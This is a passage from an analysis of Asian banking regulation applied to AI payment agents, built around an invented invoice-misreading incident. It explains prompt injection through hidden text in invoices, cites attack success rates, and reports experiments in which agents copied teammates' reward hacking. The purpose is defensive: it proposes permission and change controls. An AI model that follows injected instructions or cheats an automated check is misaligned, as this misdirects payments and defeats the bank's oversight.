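These duties apply to each bank separately and concern its own suppliers. If five banks in Singapore rent the same model to read invoices, one update can make all five misread the same layout at the same time. Their exit plans could also fail together if they all name the same backup provider.

The RBI already tells banks to assess the risk of giving many services to one supplier, or material services to a few. MAS's proposal would have banks monitor and manage concentration by supplier and region, and map how their material arrangements connect, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Proposes New Third-Party Risk Management Guidelines to Cover All Third-Party Services* (2026). Reed Smith adds that banks should judge how easily they could replace each service.

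A bank cannot see how much its competitors depend on the same model providers. MAS could, because every institution would send it a register of material arrangements twice a year, including important sub-contractors where possible. This is the strongest reason to accept the paperwork that ASIFMA dislikes. If banks listed model providers only when they chose to classify the arrangements as outsourcing, MAS would underestimate this shared dependence.

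MAS could see from the registers where the risk lies, but it would have few ways to reduce it. These rules apply to a model provider mainly through its customers' contracts. MAS can order a bank to end a contract, but that would hardly help if there were no good alternative. The European Union, by contrast, oversees the most critical technology suppliers directly.

### South Korea's separate networks

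South Korea long took a different approach to outside suppliers. After a cyber attack in March 2013 disabled computers at banks and broadcasters, its financial regulators required institutions to keep their internal systems on a network separate from the internet. Banks therefore could not use software accessed over the internet, like the payments bank's rented model, for internal work unless the regulator made an exception.

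The rule would have prevented the hypothetical incident because it would have barred the agent. A Korean bank could have built a similar agent only with a model on its own machines, where no outsider could change it over a weekend. The rule also spared banks much of the effort of vetting internet services, because it kept most of them out. But it kept out useful services too, and network separation doesn't protect against errors in software already inside.

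In August 2024 South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, published a plan to relax the rule in stages. Institutions could first apply to use generative AI through a regulatory sandbox, which lets a firm try a service under a conditional exemption. The commission also allowed wider use of software sold as a service. Over the longer term it planned a new law that would give institutions more freedom to design their own security and hold them more accountable for the results. South Korea is moving towards the position of Singapore and Hong Kong, where a bank may use almost any supplier it can justify, but it is doing so service by service, so the regulator can review each use of AI before it starts.

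### Contract terms that could have given warning

MAS's expectations would at least push the payments bank to ask its provider for more. According to CMS, the terms that MAS's draft proposes for material arrangements include a right to receive information, reports of adverse events, performance benchmarks, and a framework for modifying the arrangement. MAS's final AI guidelines, published in October, also make institutions accountable for AI that third parties supply, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The general terms don't mention model updates, so the bank's lawyers would have to work out how they apply to those updates.

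| Contract term | Does a general rule point to it? | Effect in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit every three years | Notice 658 | None: the damage took three days |
| Right to request information | Notice 658 | None, unless the bank happened to ask that week |
| Reports of adverse events | Proposed Guidelines | Little: the provider saw no failure |
| Benchmark for average accuracy | Proposed Guidelines, loosely | None: the new version was as good or better on almost every invoice |
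| Benchmark for each invoice layout | No | Could have exposed the fault, if the sample included that layout |
| 30 days' notice of any new version | Proposed Guidelines, loosely | Time to try the new version on old invoices |
| Version number in every answer | No | An alert on the first invoice after the change |
| Right to stay on a fixed version | No | No change until the bank chose one |

The last three could have kept the agent from paying the wrong account. Many providers already let customers ask for a fixed, dated version of a model, so the bank might have been able to choose one and write it into the contract without negotiating. Notice of a new version also helps, but only if someone at the bank tests the new model before the agent uses it. Checking the version number is the simplest of the three. If the agent had compared it with the one on file and stopped when they differed, the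 bank would have paid some invoices late but none to the wrong account.

A fixed version lasts only until the provider retires it. The termination rights in Notice 658 don't help, because they all belong to the bank, so the bank also needs protection if the provider withdraws the model. Financial firms have faced this problem with cloud suppliers, and a white paper on cloud contracts by SIFMA (2024), an American securities industry association, has a separate heading for termination, non-renewal and suspension by the provider. For a model, a useful clause would guarantee that the old version stays available for some months after the new one appears. The bank could then run both on the same invoices, compare the account numbers, and go back to the old version if they differed.

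Contract wording also affects whether the misreading counts as a failure. MAS's proposed definition of a material arrangement refers to a supplier that fails to provide the service "in accordance with" the agreement. If the provider promised only that the model would answer 99.9 per cent of the time, it kept its promise on all three days. To hold the provider responsible for a misread account number, the bank needs a promise about accuracy. A company that sells a general-purpose model will probably agree to the version terms but refuse the accuracy terms, which leaves the bank to catch the errors itself.

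## Access control

Because the bank has to catch the model's errors itself, it matters a great deal what it lets the agent access. Access control covers who may enter a system and what they may do inside it. Supervisors wrote the access control provisions for staff, who have a job, a password and a manager, and who eventually leave. An agent has a task and a way of logging in, so the bank has to work out how each provision applies to it.

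### What supervisors require

Singapore's most detailed text on access control is MAS's Technology Risk Management Guidelines, which set out three principles for giving staff access. Least privilege means that people get only the access their job requires, whatever their rank. Segregation of duties means that different groups of employees handle IT functions such as system design, access administration and backup. "Never alone" means that two people carry out a sensitive task together, or one does it and another checks it. Under the guidelines, a system's owner approves access to it and reviews that access periodically, and the bank keeps logs that identify each user.

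MAS's binding *Notice on Cyber Hygiene* (2024) requires banks to protect administrative accounts, meaning every user account with full privileges and unrestricted access to something such as a database or an application. Banks must use multi-factor authentication (two or more proofs of identity) for administrative accounts on critical systems and for all accounts on any system they use to access customer information through the internet. When MAS brought in the first version, the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2019) explained that administrators of critical systems need multi-factor authentication however they connect, even over a leased line.

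Hong Kong's provisions are in module TM-G-1, HKMA's *General Principles for Technology Risk Management* (2003), and HKMA's *Supervisory Approach on Cyber Risk Management* (2024) still cites it. Under TM-G-1, every user should have a unique ID, and payments should require stronger authentication than routine work. A bank that finds it hard to separate some IT duties may use a compensating control instead, such as having a colleague review the work.

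The Reserve Bank of India's (RBI's) *Master Direction on Information Technology Governance, Risk, Controls and Assurance Practices* (2023) allowed banks to give access only for a valid business need and required them to closely supervise staff with elevated access. On 31 July 2026 the RBI replaced that Direction, for commercial banks, with new Directions on cybersecurity and technology risk. The RBI's list of *Master Directions* shows an update on 1 October. The new Directions keep both duties, name least privilege and separation of duties, and include an instruction to watch for abnormal changes in how users log on.

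The 2023 edition of Bank Negara Malaysia's (BNM) technology policy set binding standards for access control in paragraphs 10.52 to 10.60, according to ARCON's *Bank Negara (Malaysia) Policy Document Risk Management in Technology (RMiT)*. Its principles included denying access by default, setting time limits on access rights, and requiring two people for some activities. BNM issued a revised policy on 28 November 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bank Negara Malaysia revises policy document on Risk Management in Technology* (2026), so a bank that built its controls on the 2023 paragraphs has to check them against the new ones. The revised text, reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework's catalogue, also requires a bank's risk framework to identify risks from adopting new or emerging technology. A Malaysian bank therefore has to assess an agent as a new technology as well as decide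 what the agent may access.

| Provision | Singapore | Hong Kong | India (commercial banks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Guideline | Guideline, strictest for privileged accounts | Binding |
| Separation of duties | Guideline | Guideline, compensating controls allowed | Binding |
| Multi-factor authentication | Binding for administrative accounts on critical systems and for customer information reached through the internet | Guideline, with payments as an example | Binding for privileged users of critical systems |
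| Logs of user activity | Guideline | Guideline | Binding |
| Review of access rights | Guideline, no fixed interval | Guideline, yearly as an example | Binding duties to review privileged activity and deactivate dormant accounts |

### Whose account does the agent use?

The quickest way to start a pilot is to let the agent log in as the clerk whose work it is taking over. The payment system needs no changes, because the clerk already has an account.

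The HKMA wants each user to have a unique ID so that a bank can hold that user accountable. Running an agent under a clerk's account defeats that purpose. The log would show the clerk releasing 2,000 payments a day, including some while she was away from her desk. The agent would also have access to everything else she can open, including her email and perhaps the files of clients whose invoices it never handles. When she leaves the bank, it should revoke her access promptly, but it would have to keep her account active for the agent to continue making payments.

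The agent therefore needs its own identity, and the Guidelines already cover this kind of identity as a service account, which software uses to reach other software. MAS expects a bank to manage these accounts and monitor them for suspicious or unauthorised activity. In practice, they are often the worst-maintained accounts in a company. Nobody logs in as them, so unused permissions build up unnoticed, and IT staff hesitate to change their passwords in case a forgotten program depends on them.

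An account is easy to monitor when a script uses it, because the script makes the same requests in the same order every time and any departure stands out. An AI agent may take different steps for each invoice, but the bank can still check a ratio that should hold whatever steps the agent takes. For instance, paying one invoice should normally mean opening one client record, so an agent that opens 40 records to pay one invoice deserves attention even if it had permission to open them all.

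The HKMA also suggests that each application have an information owner, a named individual who is accountable for protecting its information and who approves other people's access. The person accountable for the agent's account should be a manager in the payments business who can explain what the agent is for, since the engineers who built it will tend to give it whatever access makes it work.

If the bank runs 20 copies of the agent at once under the same account, the log needs to show which copy handled each invoice and which version of the model it used. The bank in the invented incident could then have found and rechecked the 6,000 or so payments made since the update before more suppliers complained. The log also needs to include the text the model received and the answer it gave. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a wrong account number came from the invoice, the model or the bank's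 own software. The RBI asks for audit trails detailed enough to serve as forensic evidence and help settle disputes, and a bare list of payments would not meet that standard for an agent.

If the only record of a payment comes from the agent that made it, the record will be wrong whenever the agent is mistaken about what it did. The payment system should write its own log, in a place the agent's account cannot edit.

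Some agents act on behalf of an employee. A banker might ask one to summarise a client's file, and if the agent has wide access of its own, it could show her a file that she is not allowed to open. The software should therefore allow only what both her permissions and the agent's permit. Agents that customers send to the bank raise a separate identity problem, because the bank does not issue their accounts.

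### Strong authentication without a person

MAS gives three examples of authentication factors: something the account holder knows, something they have, and something they are, such as biometrics. Multi-factor authentication is hard to apply to software because a program has no fingerprint and cannot read a code from a phone.

The duty to use multi-factor authentication could still cover the agent's account. If the agent runs on a cloud service and fetches client records over the internet, its account is on a system that the bank uses to access customer information through the internet, and the Notice makes no exception for software accounts. MAS's list of factors is open-ended, so the bank could have the agent present a secret and also prove, with a key locked inside tamper-resistant hardware, that it is running on an approved machine. Storing two passwords in the same file would give less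 protection, because a thief who copied the file would have both.

The other duty, on administrative accounts, should not apply to an agent that follows least privilege, because the agent never has full privileges and unrestricted access. It is more likely to apply to the people who control the agent. Anyone who can rewrite the agent's standing instructions, connect it to new tools and raise its S$50,000 limit has something close to unrestricted control of an application. Many teams treat these instructions as ordinary text and let several people edit them through a web page. If those people's logins count as administrative accounts, the bank must secure each one, and must add multi-factor authentication if the agent is a critical system.

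India's 2023 Direction defined a privileged user as one with significantly greater powers than most users of a system. An agent that can release 2,000 payments a day without a colleague's approval would fit that definition, though it might not count as administrative under Singapore's rules.

### How much access the task needs

To pay an invoice, the agent has to read that invoice, check whether the client has enough money, create a payment and record it. It does not need access to other clients' records or staff email, or permission to change a supplier's saved bank details. It does not need to see the client's balance either, because the account system could return just a yes or no on whether the balance covers the payment.

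A bank can list the permissions a script needs by reading its code, but for an agent that plans its own steps, the bank has to guess. It tends to guess generously, because an agent that lacks a permission gets stuck until someone steps in. MAS ties access to the roles and responsibilities of staff, but an agent's role may be a single sentence, such as "help corporate clients with payments", that would justify nearly any permission. The bank needs to write a mandate that sets limits on what the agent may do, such as payment size, payee and purpose, and derive the permissions from it.

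Periodic access reviews suit agents badly if they are far apart. A developer can connect an agent to a new tool in an afternoon, and a yearly review, the interval the HKMA gives as an example, could leave an unneeded connection in place for months. But agents are easier to review than people, because the bank can list the permissions an agent used in the past 30 days and withdraw the rest without offending anyone. The bank will have to restore a few rarely used permissions, such as one for year-end work, when the agent needs them again.

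Reviews should also find abandoned pilots whose agent accounts are still open. The RBI requires banks to deactivate dormant accounts, which is important for agents because an unused one may still be able to create payments.

### Can one agent prepare and release a payment?

For payments under S$50,000, the hypothetical agent does everything from reading the invoice to releasing the money. In a payments department, one employee (the maker) usually enters the payment and another (the checker) releases it. An auditor would object if the bank gave one clerk the whole job.

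It isn't clear that the agent breaches the Guidelines by doing both. MAS wants to ensure that "no one person" has access to perform sensitive system functions, and an agent is not a person. The Guidelines' examples of sensitive functions are also technical, such as creating cryptographic keys or using administrative accounts, whereas releasing a supplier's payment is a business function. However, MAS says that a bank may judge sensitivity by how critical the system is and how confidential its data are, so a careful bank could apply the principle to payments. A less careful bank could build the agent as described and argue that it had complied with the wording of the Guidelines, though it would find it harder to argue that it had complied with their "spirit".

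A test before launch can't replace a checker for an AI agent in the way it can for conventional software. Banks already let software do all these jobs, which is a reasonable argument for letting an agent do them too. But a payroll program can both calculate salaries and send them because one person wrote it, another tested it, and it has followed the same steps every month since. The HKMA's expectation that developers stay out of live systems protects this arrangement, because it stops anyone from changing the program after the test. With an agent, nobody has reviewed how the model will interpret an invoice that arrives tomorrow.

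The better design splits the work between two programs with separate accounts. The agent's account can create a payment but cannot release it. A conventional program releases the payment only if it meets conditions that staff have written and tested. A bank would put its runtime check in this second program, to test each proposed action against the agent's mandate before the action goes through. The agent must not be able to edit the conditions or log in as the releasing program, because either would let it get its own payments released.

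For critical applications, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) forbids manual intervention in data as it passes from one application to another, to prevent unauthorised changes. An employee who corrected an account number between the two systems could breach that rule, so a human checker would have to work inside one of them, under her own login. An agent's changes are not manual, but they raise much of the same concern, because the agent takes data out of one system, interprets it and enters a new version in the next. The RBI also requires banks to test automated transfers, build in checks and balances and keep an audit trail. These duties fit an agent better than the ban on manual intervention does.

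### Two agents built on the same model

A bank might prefer a second agent as the checker because it can read untidy invoices that a conventional program can't. The second agent could have its own account, instructions and log, and this arrangement would look like separation of duties on an organisation chart.

A second agent's value as a check depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the invented incident, the first agent got 90 of 6,000 payments wrong, or 1.5 per cent. Suppose the second agent also misreads 1.5 per cent of invoices, but its errors are independent of the first agent's. It would then miss only one or two of the 90 wrong payments. If it runs on the same model, though, it will probably misread the same layout with two account numbers, and could approve all 90. The bank would then have doubled its model bill without catching any of the errors, and its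 log would show the wrong payments as confirmed.

The relevant figure is therefore the checker's error rate on the invoices that the first agent got wrong. Its error rate on all invoices would be 1.5 per cent in both cases, so it would not distinguish a useful checker from a useless one. The bank can estimate the relevant figure from old invoices whose correct payees it knows, but it needs a large sample because errors are rare.

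A model from another provider should help, but how much is uncertain, because companies train their models on much of the same text and an ambiguous page is ambiguous to all of them. Giving the checker different information helps more. A checker that compares the account number with the one the client used last time would have caught most of the 90, and a few lines of conventional code can make that comparison.

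Separation of duties among staff also works because a fraudster has to corrupt two people, each of whom risks prison. Two agents running the same model face no such risk, and one well-made document may mislead both. The HKMA allows compensating controls, so a bank can argue that a second agent amounts to a peer review, but that argument is weak when both agents would fail for the same reason.

### A permitted action for a bad reason

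Access rules determine, in the HKMA's words, "what application functions, system resources and data a user can access". They do not cover the user's reasons for using that access. This gap is tolerable with staff, because most employees have sensible reasons for what they do, and training, supervision and the threat of dismissal deal with many of the others. It is harder to tolerate with an agent, whose reasons come from the text it is given, including text written by strangers.

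In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an invoice, an email or a web page. A person may not notice them, because they can be in tiny print or in a part of the file that does not appear on screen. The model receives the bank's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which part is instructions and which is only data. It may then follow the attacker's instructions, for example by sending a payment to a different account.

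If an attacker hid text in an invoice to make an agent create a payment, the agent's request would pass every access check. The agent's account is genuine, it may create payments, the amount is under the limit, and the request comes from the right machine. Stronger defences against intruders don't change this. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), an HKMA circular about outsiders who use AI to attack banks, counts zero trust among the defences that banks already have. Zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the bank's network, but this attacker never enters the network or sends a request.

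A forged invoice can deceive a clerk as well as an agent, but the clerk may become suspicious the second time or mention it to a colleague, while the same trick may work on the agent repeatedly. If the model's provider sells it to the public, an attacker can also practise on the same model before sending the bank anything.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 simulated work settings. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts led an agent to break its rules, including by taking illicit financial actions. That is about one attempt in 30, but an attacker can easily make many attempts. When the researchers turned the best attacks into a test for 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on one model also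 often worked on others, which is another reason not to count a checker from another provider as fully independent.

Models have become harder to fool since then. In tests of agents that operate a web browser, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded 11.2 per cent of the time in August 2025, with its safeguards on, and about 1 per cent of the time against a newer model that November. A bank should still be wary of a low rate. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, for most of which the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

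Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the agent, so it falls under the vulnerability duties in MAS's cyber hygiene Notice, which is legally binding on banks in Singapore. Where no security patch exists for a vulnerability, MAS requires the bank to put controls in place to reduce the risk. No model update has eliminated prompt injection, so a bank that relies only on its provider's latest version would probably not meet this requirement. It needs its own controls that still work when an injection succeeds.

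### Narrower permissions

The most promising controls limit the damage a model's bad judgement can do, without trying to improve that judgement. The old rules already suggest several of them.

One safeguard is to replace passwords that last for months with digital tokens that expire after, say, five minutes. The HKMA described a manual version of this in 2003, in which a bank would keep the password to an emergency account in a sealed envelope in the data centre, release it only with formal approval, and change it as soon as the borrower returned it. The RBI likewise wants banks to grant access when it is required and for a specific duration. A short-lived token limits the damage from theft because the thief has only minutes to use it. It does little against prompt injection, because the agent acts on the hidden instruction while its token is still valid.

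Tying the permission to a single task gives more protection. When an invoice arrives, a conventional program could issue a token that lets the agent read that invoice, check whether that client has enough money, and create one payment from that client's account. Hidden instructions to open another client's file or make 50 payments would then fail, even if the model tried to follow them. The program has to take the client's identity from the login used to upload the invoice, because an attacker could change the name printed on it.

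The payee and the amount are harder because the bank learns both from the invoice, which it cannot trust. It needs another source for at least one of them. The client could keep a list of approved suppliers and their account numbers, and the agent's token would cover payments only to those accounts. An invoice with any other account number would go to a member of staff. The agent must not be able to add suppliers to the list, since an attacker would ask it to do that first.

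This would have stopped most of the 90 wrong payments, assuming that few of the misread numbers belonged to approved suppliers, and the extra work looks manageable. If 5 per cent of genuine invoices come from new suppliers, that makes 100 a day, and the fault would have added about 30 more. At three minutes each, 130 invoices take six and a half hours, which is a day's work for one clerk, compared with the 12 or 13 the agent replaced. The clerk would also have seen about 30 invoices with the same layout on the first day, and might well have asked why.

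The invented bank's S$50,000 limit on each payment is not enough, because at 2,000 payments a day the agent could in principle still send out almost S$100 million without anyone's approval. An attacker who knows the limit can avoid the approval check by asking for S$49,000. The bank should add a daily total for each client, set a little above what that client normally spends, and a much lower limit for the first payment to any new account. The payment system has to enforce these limits, because an attacker could persuade the model to ignore limits written only in its instructions.

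In India, customers also act as a check, because the RBI requires banks to notify them, through an alternate channel, of every payment above a value they choose. A company that sets the value low would learn of an unusual payment within minutes. This helps only if the notice shows where the money went and someone at the company reads it, and a company that pays 60 suppliers a day may not read every notice.

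An approved supplier can still send an invoice for too much, with or without hidden text, and the agent will pay it if the total is under the limits. Permissions don't check whether a high price is correct, so the bank would need to compare the invoice with the client's purchase order or ask someone at the client who knows what was delivered.

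## Change management and testing

Change management is the process of deciding whether to change a system, checking the change and putting it into use. A bank grants permissions to an agent it has tested. If the agent later behaves differently, it keeps those permissions, even though the bank's reasons for granting them may no longer hold.

Supervisors take change management seriously because many failures start with a change the bank made deliberately. According to Rahmat Lim, MAS has observed that poor change management caused a significant number of IT incidents at financial institutions. Changes are hard to manage partly because there are so many of them. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, reviewed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Each firm made 35,000 on average, or almost 100 a day, and major changes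 led to more incidents than minor ones, as King reported in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*.

### How a bank changes a system

Singapore's banks and insurers have published non-binding advice on how change management should work, in the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) *Advisory on IT Change Management Best Practices* (2023). DBS and UBS led the working group that wrote it, with guidance from MAS.

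Suppose that after the three days of wrong payments, the invented bank wants to add one sentence to its agent's standing instructions. When an invoice shows two account numbers, the agent should use the one printed beside the supplier's name. Following the advisory, the bank would take six steps:

1. An engineer enters the request in a log that holds every change, including emergency ones, and the bank defines what would count as success or failure.
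2. The team works out what the new sentence could affect, including the systems that feed the agent and the systems the agent feeds.
3. Testers run the agent with the new sentence on old invoices, in a test environment as close as possible to the live one. They include other layouts, to make sure the agent still reads those correctly.
4. A change advisory board, a panel that reviews proposed changes, looks at the assessment and the results and authorises the release.
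5. The bank releases the new instructions outside peak hours and verifies that they work.
6. If they don't, the bank returns to the last version that worked, following a plan it wrote beforehand.

This could take days, even for a one-sentence change that someone could type into a web page in a minute. A team under pressure will be tempted to declare an emergency. ABS advises banks to define in advance what qualifies as an emergency, and to test and approve emergency changes too. The team may also argue that it only changed some wording, so the bank needs to decide beforehand that instructions to a model are part of the system.

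The British finding about major changes could mislead a bank here, because engineers often judge a change by how much code it touches, and a very small edit to an agent can affect every invoice. In security tests reported in Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the success rate of attacks over several turns of conversation was 44.83 percentage points lower when testers turned on a single setting, which makes the model Grok 4.1 Fast reason before it answers, and kept everything else the same. Cisco sells security products, but the point doesn't depend on the exact figure. A bank that turned such a setting off to save money might log the change as minor.

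The test environment is also hard to build. The bank can set up a second payment system for testing, but not a second copy of a rented model, so its tests call the same service as its live agent. This makes the tests realistic, but unless the bank has fixed the model version, the provider could update the model between testing and release, and the bank would release a version it had never tested.

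Rolling back a faulty update fixes less for an agent that moves money than for a website. Restoring the old instructions takes minutes, but the bank still has to ask the receiving banks to return payments already sent. If the agent keeps notes between invoices, the notes it wrote while the faulty version was running also remain. A rollback plan for an agent therefore needs a dated copy of its memory and a way to list everything it has done since that date.

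### The change controls in MAS's proposal

MAS's June 2026 proposal would make much of this process binding. For every system, a bank would need effective controls to prevent unauthorised changes. Before making a change, it would have to assess what could happen if the change failed or staff made it incorrectly, including the effects on upstream and downstream systems, and reduce the risks it found. For critical systems, the bank would also have to test every change before it goes live and have measures to recover the system if something goes wrong during or after the change.

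The duty to look at connected systems may help most with agents. Suppose the IT department changes the page where clients upload invoices so that it compresses scanned images to save space. The agent is unchanged, but some digits are now blurred and the model reads an 8 as a 3. The agent would continue without an error message to alert anyone. Under the proposal, the team changing the upload page would have to consider the agent first, which it could do only if the bank's records showed that the agent depends on that page.

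MAS asked the industry nine sets of questions. None in Rajah & Tann's list covers change controls, which suggests that MAS considers them largely settled. ASIFMA nevertheless commented that its members support testing changes to critical systems before release, but find it impractical to test some administrative work in advance, such as deleting a user account or restarting a server. They want the rules to require testing "except where testing is not applicable" and to let firms grant exemptions according to risk.

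The request is reasonable, since deleting an account doesn't need a test plan, but the wording is too loose. A bank could say that testing was not applicable to its provider's update because the bank only found out afterward. Even restarts are not always harmless, since restarting an agent may erase its working memory. MAS could avoid this problem by listing the kinds of work that are exempt.

The proposed testing duty also depends on whether the agent is a critical system. If the bank has decided that it isn't, the bank would still have to assess the risks of each change but would have no binding duty to test the change.

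### MAS's order against DBS

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, suffered major disruptions to its services on 29 March, 5 May, 26 September, 14 October and 20 October 2023. The one on 14 October lasted 12 hours and hit ATMs as well as digital services, according to *DBS Bank faces six-month IT suspension*. On 1 November MAS imposed three restrictions:

- DBS could make no non-essential IT changes for six months. Only changes for security, regulatory compliance and risk management could go ahead.
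- It could not acquire new business ventures for the same six months.
- It could not shrink its branch and ATM networks in Singapore. Central Banking's *MAS imposes further penalties on Singapore’s biggest lender* reported that this would last until MAS was satisfied with the bank's progress.

Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, described the pause as a way to give DBS space (Caproasia, 2023). The pause added to a penalty in force since May 2023, which required DBS to multiply its risk-weighted assets for operational risk by 1.8 and so hold more capital against operational losses.

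DBS (2023) said that a review by Accenture had found weaknesses in technology risk governance, incident management, system resilience and change management. The bank set aside S$80 million to make its systems more resilient, created a quality assurance team to check its change process independently, and said that senior managers' pay would reflect the failures.

MAS let the pause on DBS's non-essential activities end on 30 April 2024 but kept the 1.8 multiplier, as Ang (2024) reported in *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays*. Two days later, DBS's online services went down again. On 7 May, MAS was still following up to ensure DBS found the root cause, according to The Straits Times' *MAS to ensure DBS identifies root cause of recent disruptions*.

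The case shows that MAS will stop a bank from changing its systems when it loses confidence in how the bank runs them. For a large bank, six months without new features probably costs far more than the S$1 million maximum fine for breaching a technology Notice. The case doesn't prove that bad changes caused the outages, since Accenture named three other weaknesses and DBS described the 14 October failure as a data centre incident.

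Under a similar order, the payments bank could not switch to a cheaper model, and could improve the agent's instructions only if the edit counted as risk management. But its provider, which the order would not bind, could keep updating the model. The pause would keep the agent unchanged only if the bank had locked it to one version of the model. Even then, the provider might retire that version in the fourth month, and the bank would have to persuade MAS that a replacement was essential.

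### What counts as a change

The payments agent's behaviour depends on much more than its code. Many of the things that can alter it fall outside the change process.

| What can alter the agent's behaviour | Who alters it | Do the rules treat it as a change? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's software around the model | Bank engineers | Yes |
| Standing instructions | Bank staff | Yes |
| A different model, or different settings | Bank staff | Yes |
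| An update to the model under the same name | Model provider | Unclear |
| A new tool | Bank staff, or the agent itself | Yes if staff connect it; unclear if the agent finds it |
| What an existing tool returns | Another team or an outside company | Yes if another team at the bank changes its system; otherwise unclear |
| Memory | The agent, as it works | No |
| Invoices and other material the agent reads | Clients and suppliers | No |

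The provider's update is the most important unclear case. Under MAS's 2021 Guidelines, banks should assess, test and approve changes to their information assets, which include software a supplier uses to serve them. On that reading, the bank in the invented incident should have tested the update. The proposed Notice would have banks assess "proposed changes to their systems" beforehand, but it is unclear whether that covers an update nobody proposed to the bank.

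The proposal could be read more strictly, because it would also require controls that prevent unauthorised changes, and the bank never authorised the update. On that reading, a bank that let its provider update the model freely would be in breach from the start, and almost every bank would have to insist on fixed versions. MAS should say which reading it intends, because contracts that banks sign now may still be running when the Notice takes effect.

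These texts do not cover the last two rows of the table under any reading. MAS's separate proposal on operational risk does not cover them either, because it concerns risks from "planned changes" in an institution's operations, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on updated guidelines on operational risk management*. An institution does not plan what an agent writes in its own memory or what suppliers print on their invoices.

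### When the bank has changed nothing

A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, so the same model can behave differently when that text changes. If the accounting program that produces 5 per cent of the bank's invoices redesigned its template, the agent would receive 100 unfamiliar pages a day from the next morning, and the bank's change log would not record the change.

Text from other agents can have a larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Some agents cheated, meaning that they tried to pass the check without doing the task properly. Of the agents that saw a cheat the check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. The habit carried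 over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record.

Rejecting a cheat gave little protection, as 34 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

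The payments bank might run 20 copies of its agent and let them share notes on how they handled difficult invoices. If one copy skipped the check on a client's balance and noted that the payment went through, the others could start skipping the check too, even though the model and instructions would still be the ones the bank had approved. Vaid's agents were trying to pass a visible check, so the figures may not apply to paying invoices. But the experiments do show that what an agent reads can change its behavior a great deal, and the bank's agents would be reading the shared notes all day.

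An agent that can add to its own memory and tools may also drift on its own. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls this "mis-evolution" and includes it among the risks to evaluate. For a payments agent, the simplest answer is to remove the ability to make these additions. The bank can clear the agent's memory after each invoice and keep useful notes, such as how to read a particular supplier's layout, in a file that only staff can edit. The bank can then test and approve each edit as an ordinary change.

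### How much a test can show

Suppose the bank tests a new version of the agent on 1,000 old invoices, and it reads every one correctly. The new version may still make errors that are too rare to have appeared in the test. If the agent misreads a fraction *p* of invoices, and each invoice is an independent trial, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1,000 tests produce no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate *p* is about 0.3 per cent. This is the value at which the chance of seeing no errors, (1 − *p*)^1000, equals 0.05. A higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95 times in 100. For any large number of tests *n* without an error, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

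At 2,000 payments a day, an error rate of 0.3 per cent would mean six wrong payments a day, or 1,500 in a year of 250 working days. The true rate may be much lower, but a perfect score on 1,000 invoices can't rule out 0.3 per cent.

| Tests without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong payments the result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 60 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 a day |
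| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

A single error in the 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.47 per cent, or nine wrong payments a day. The bank can run much larger tests because it handles 30,000 invoices in 15 days and knows the correct account for nearly all the older ones, since the suppliers received their money.

In the invented incident, the new version misread 1.5 per cent of invoices. A random sample of 200 recent invoices would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 1,000 would have included about 15. Even a modest test would very likely have exposed the fault, but nobody at the bank knew there was anything to test. The calculation assumes that the test invoices are a random sample of the ones the agent will process. Banks tend to reuse the invoices they collected for the original launch, which won't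 include a layout that a supplier adopted last month.

The upper bound is also valid only if the tests are independent. If the 1,000 invoices came from 40 suppliers, with 25 from each, and the agent either reads a supplier's layout correctly or doesn't, the bank has run closer to 40 tests. The upper bound would then be about 7 per cent of suppliers. A bank should therefore report how many layouts it tested as well as how many invoices.

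Two further assumptions are that the testers notice every error and that the live agent is the same as the one they tested. A model may give different answers for the same invoice, so a layout that passed once might fail the next time. The bank should therefore test harder layouts several times. The live agent may also have notes in its memory that the test copy lacked.

Above all, some live invoices come from fraudsters, who choose what they send deliberately. A low error rate on ordinary invoices gives little protection against someone who has found the one layout in 10,000 that the model misreads and sends it every day.

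### Swapping the model

Replacing the model is about the easiest large change a bank can make to an agent. An engineer edits one line, and the agent's name, permissions and S$50,000 limit stay the same. A bank might do it because the new model costs less and reads invoices just as well.

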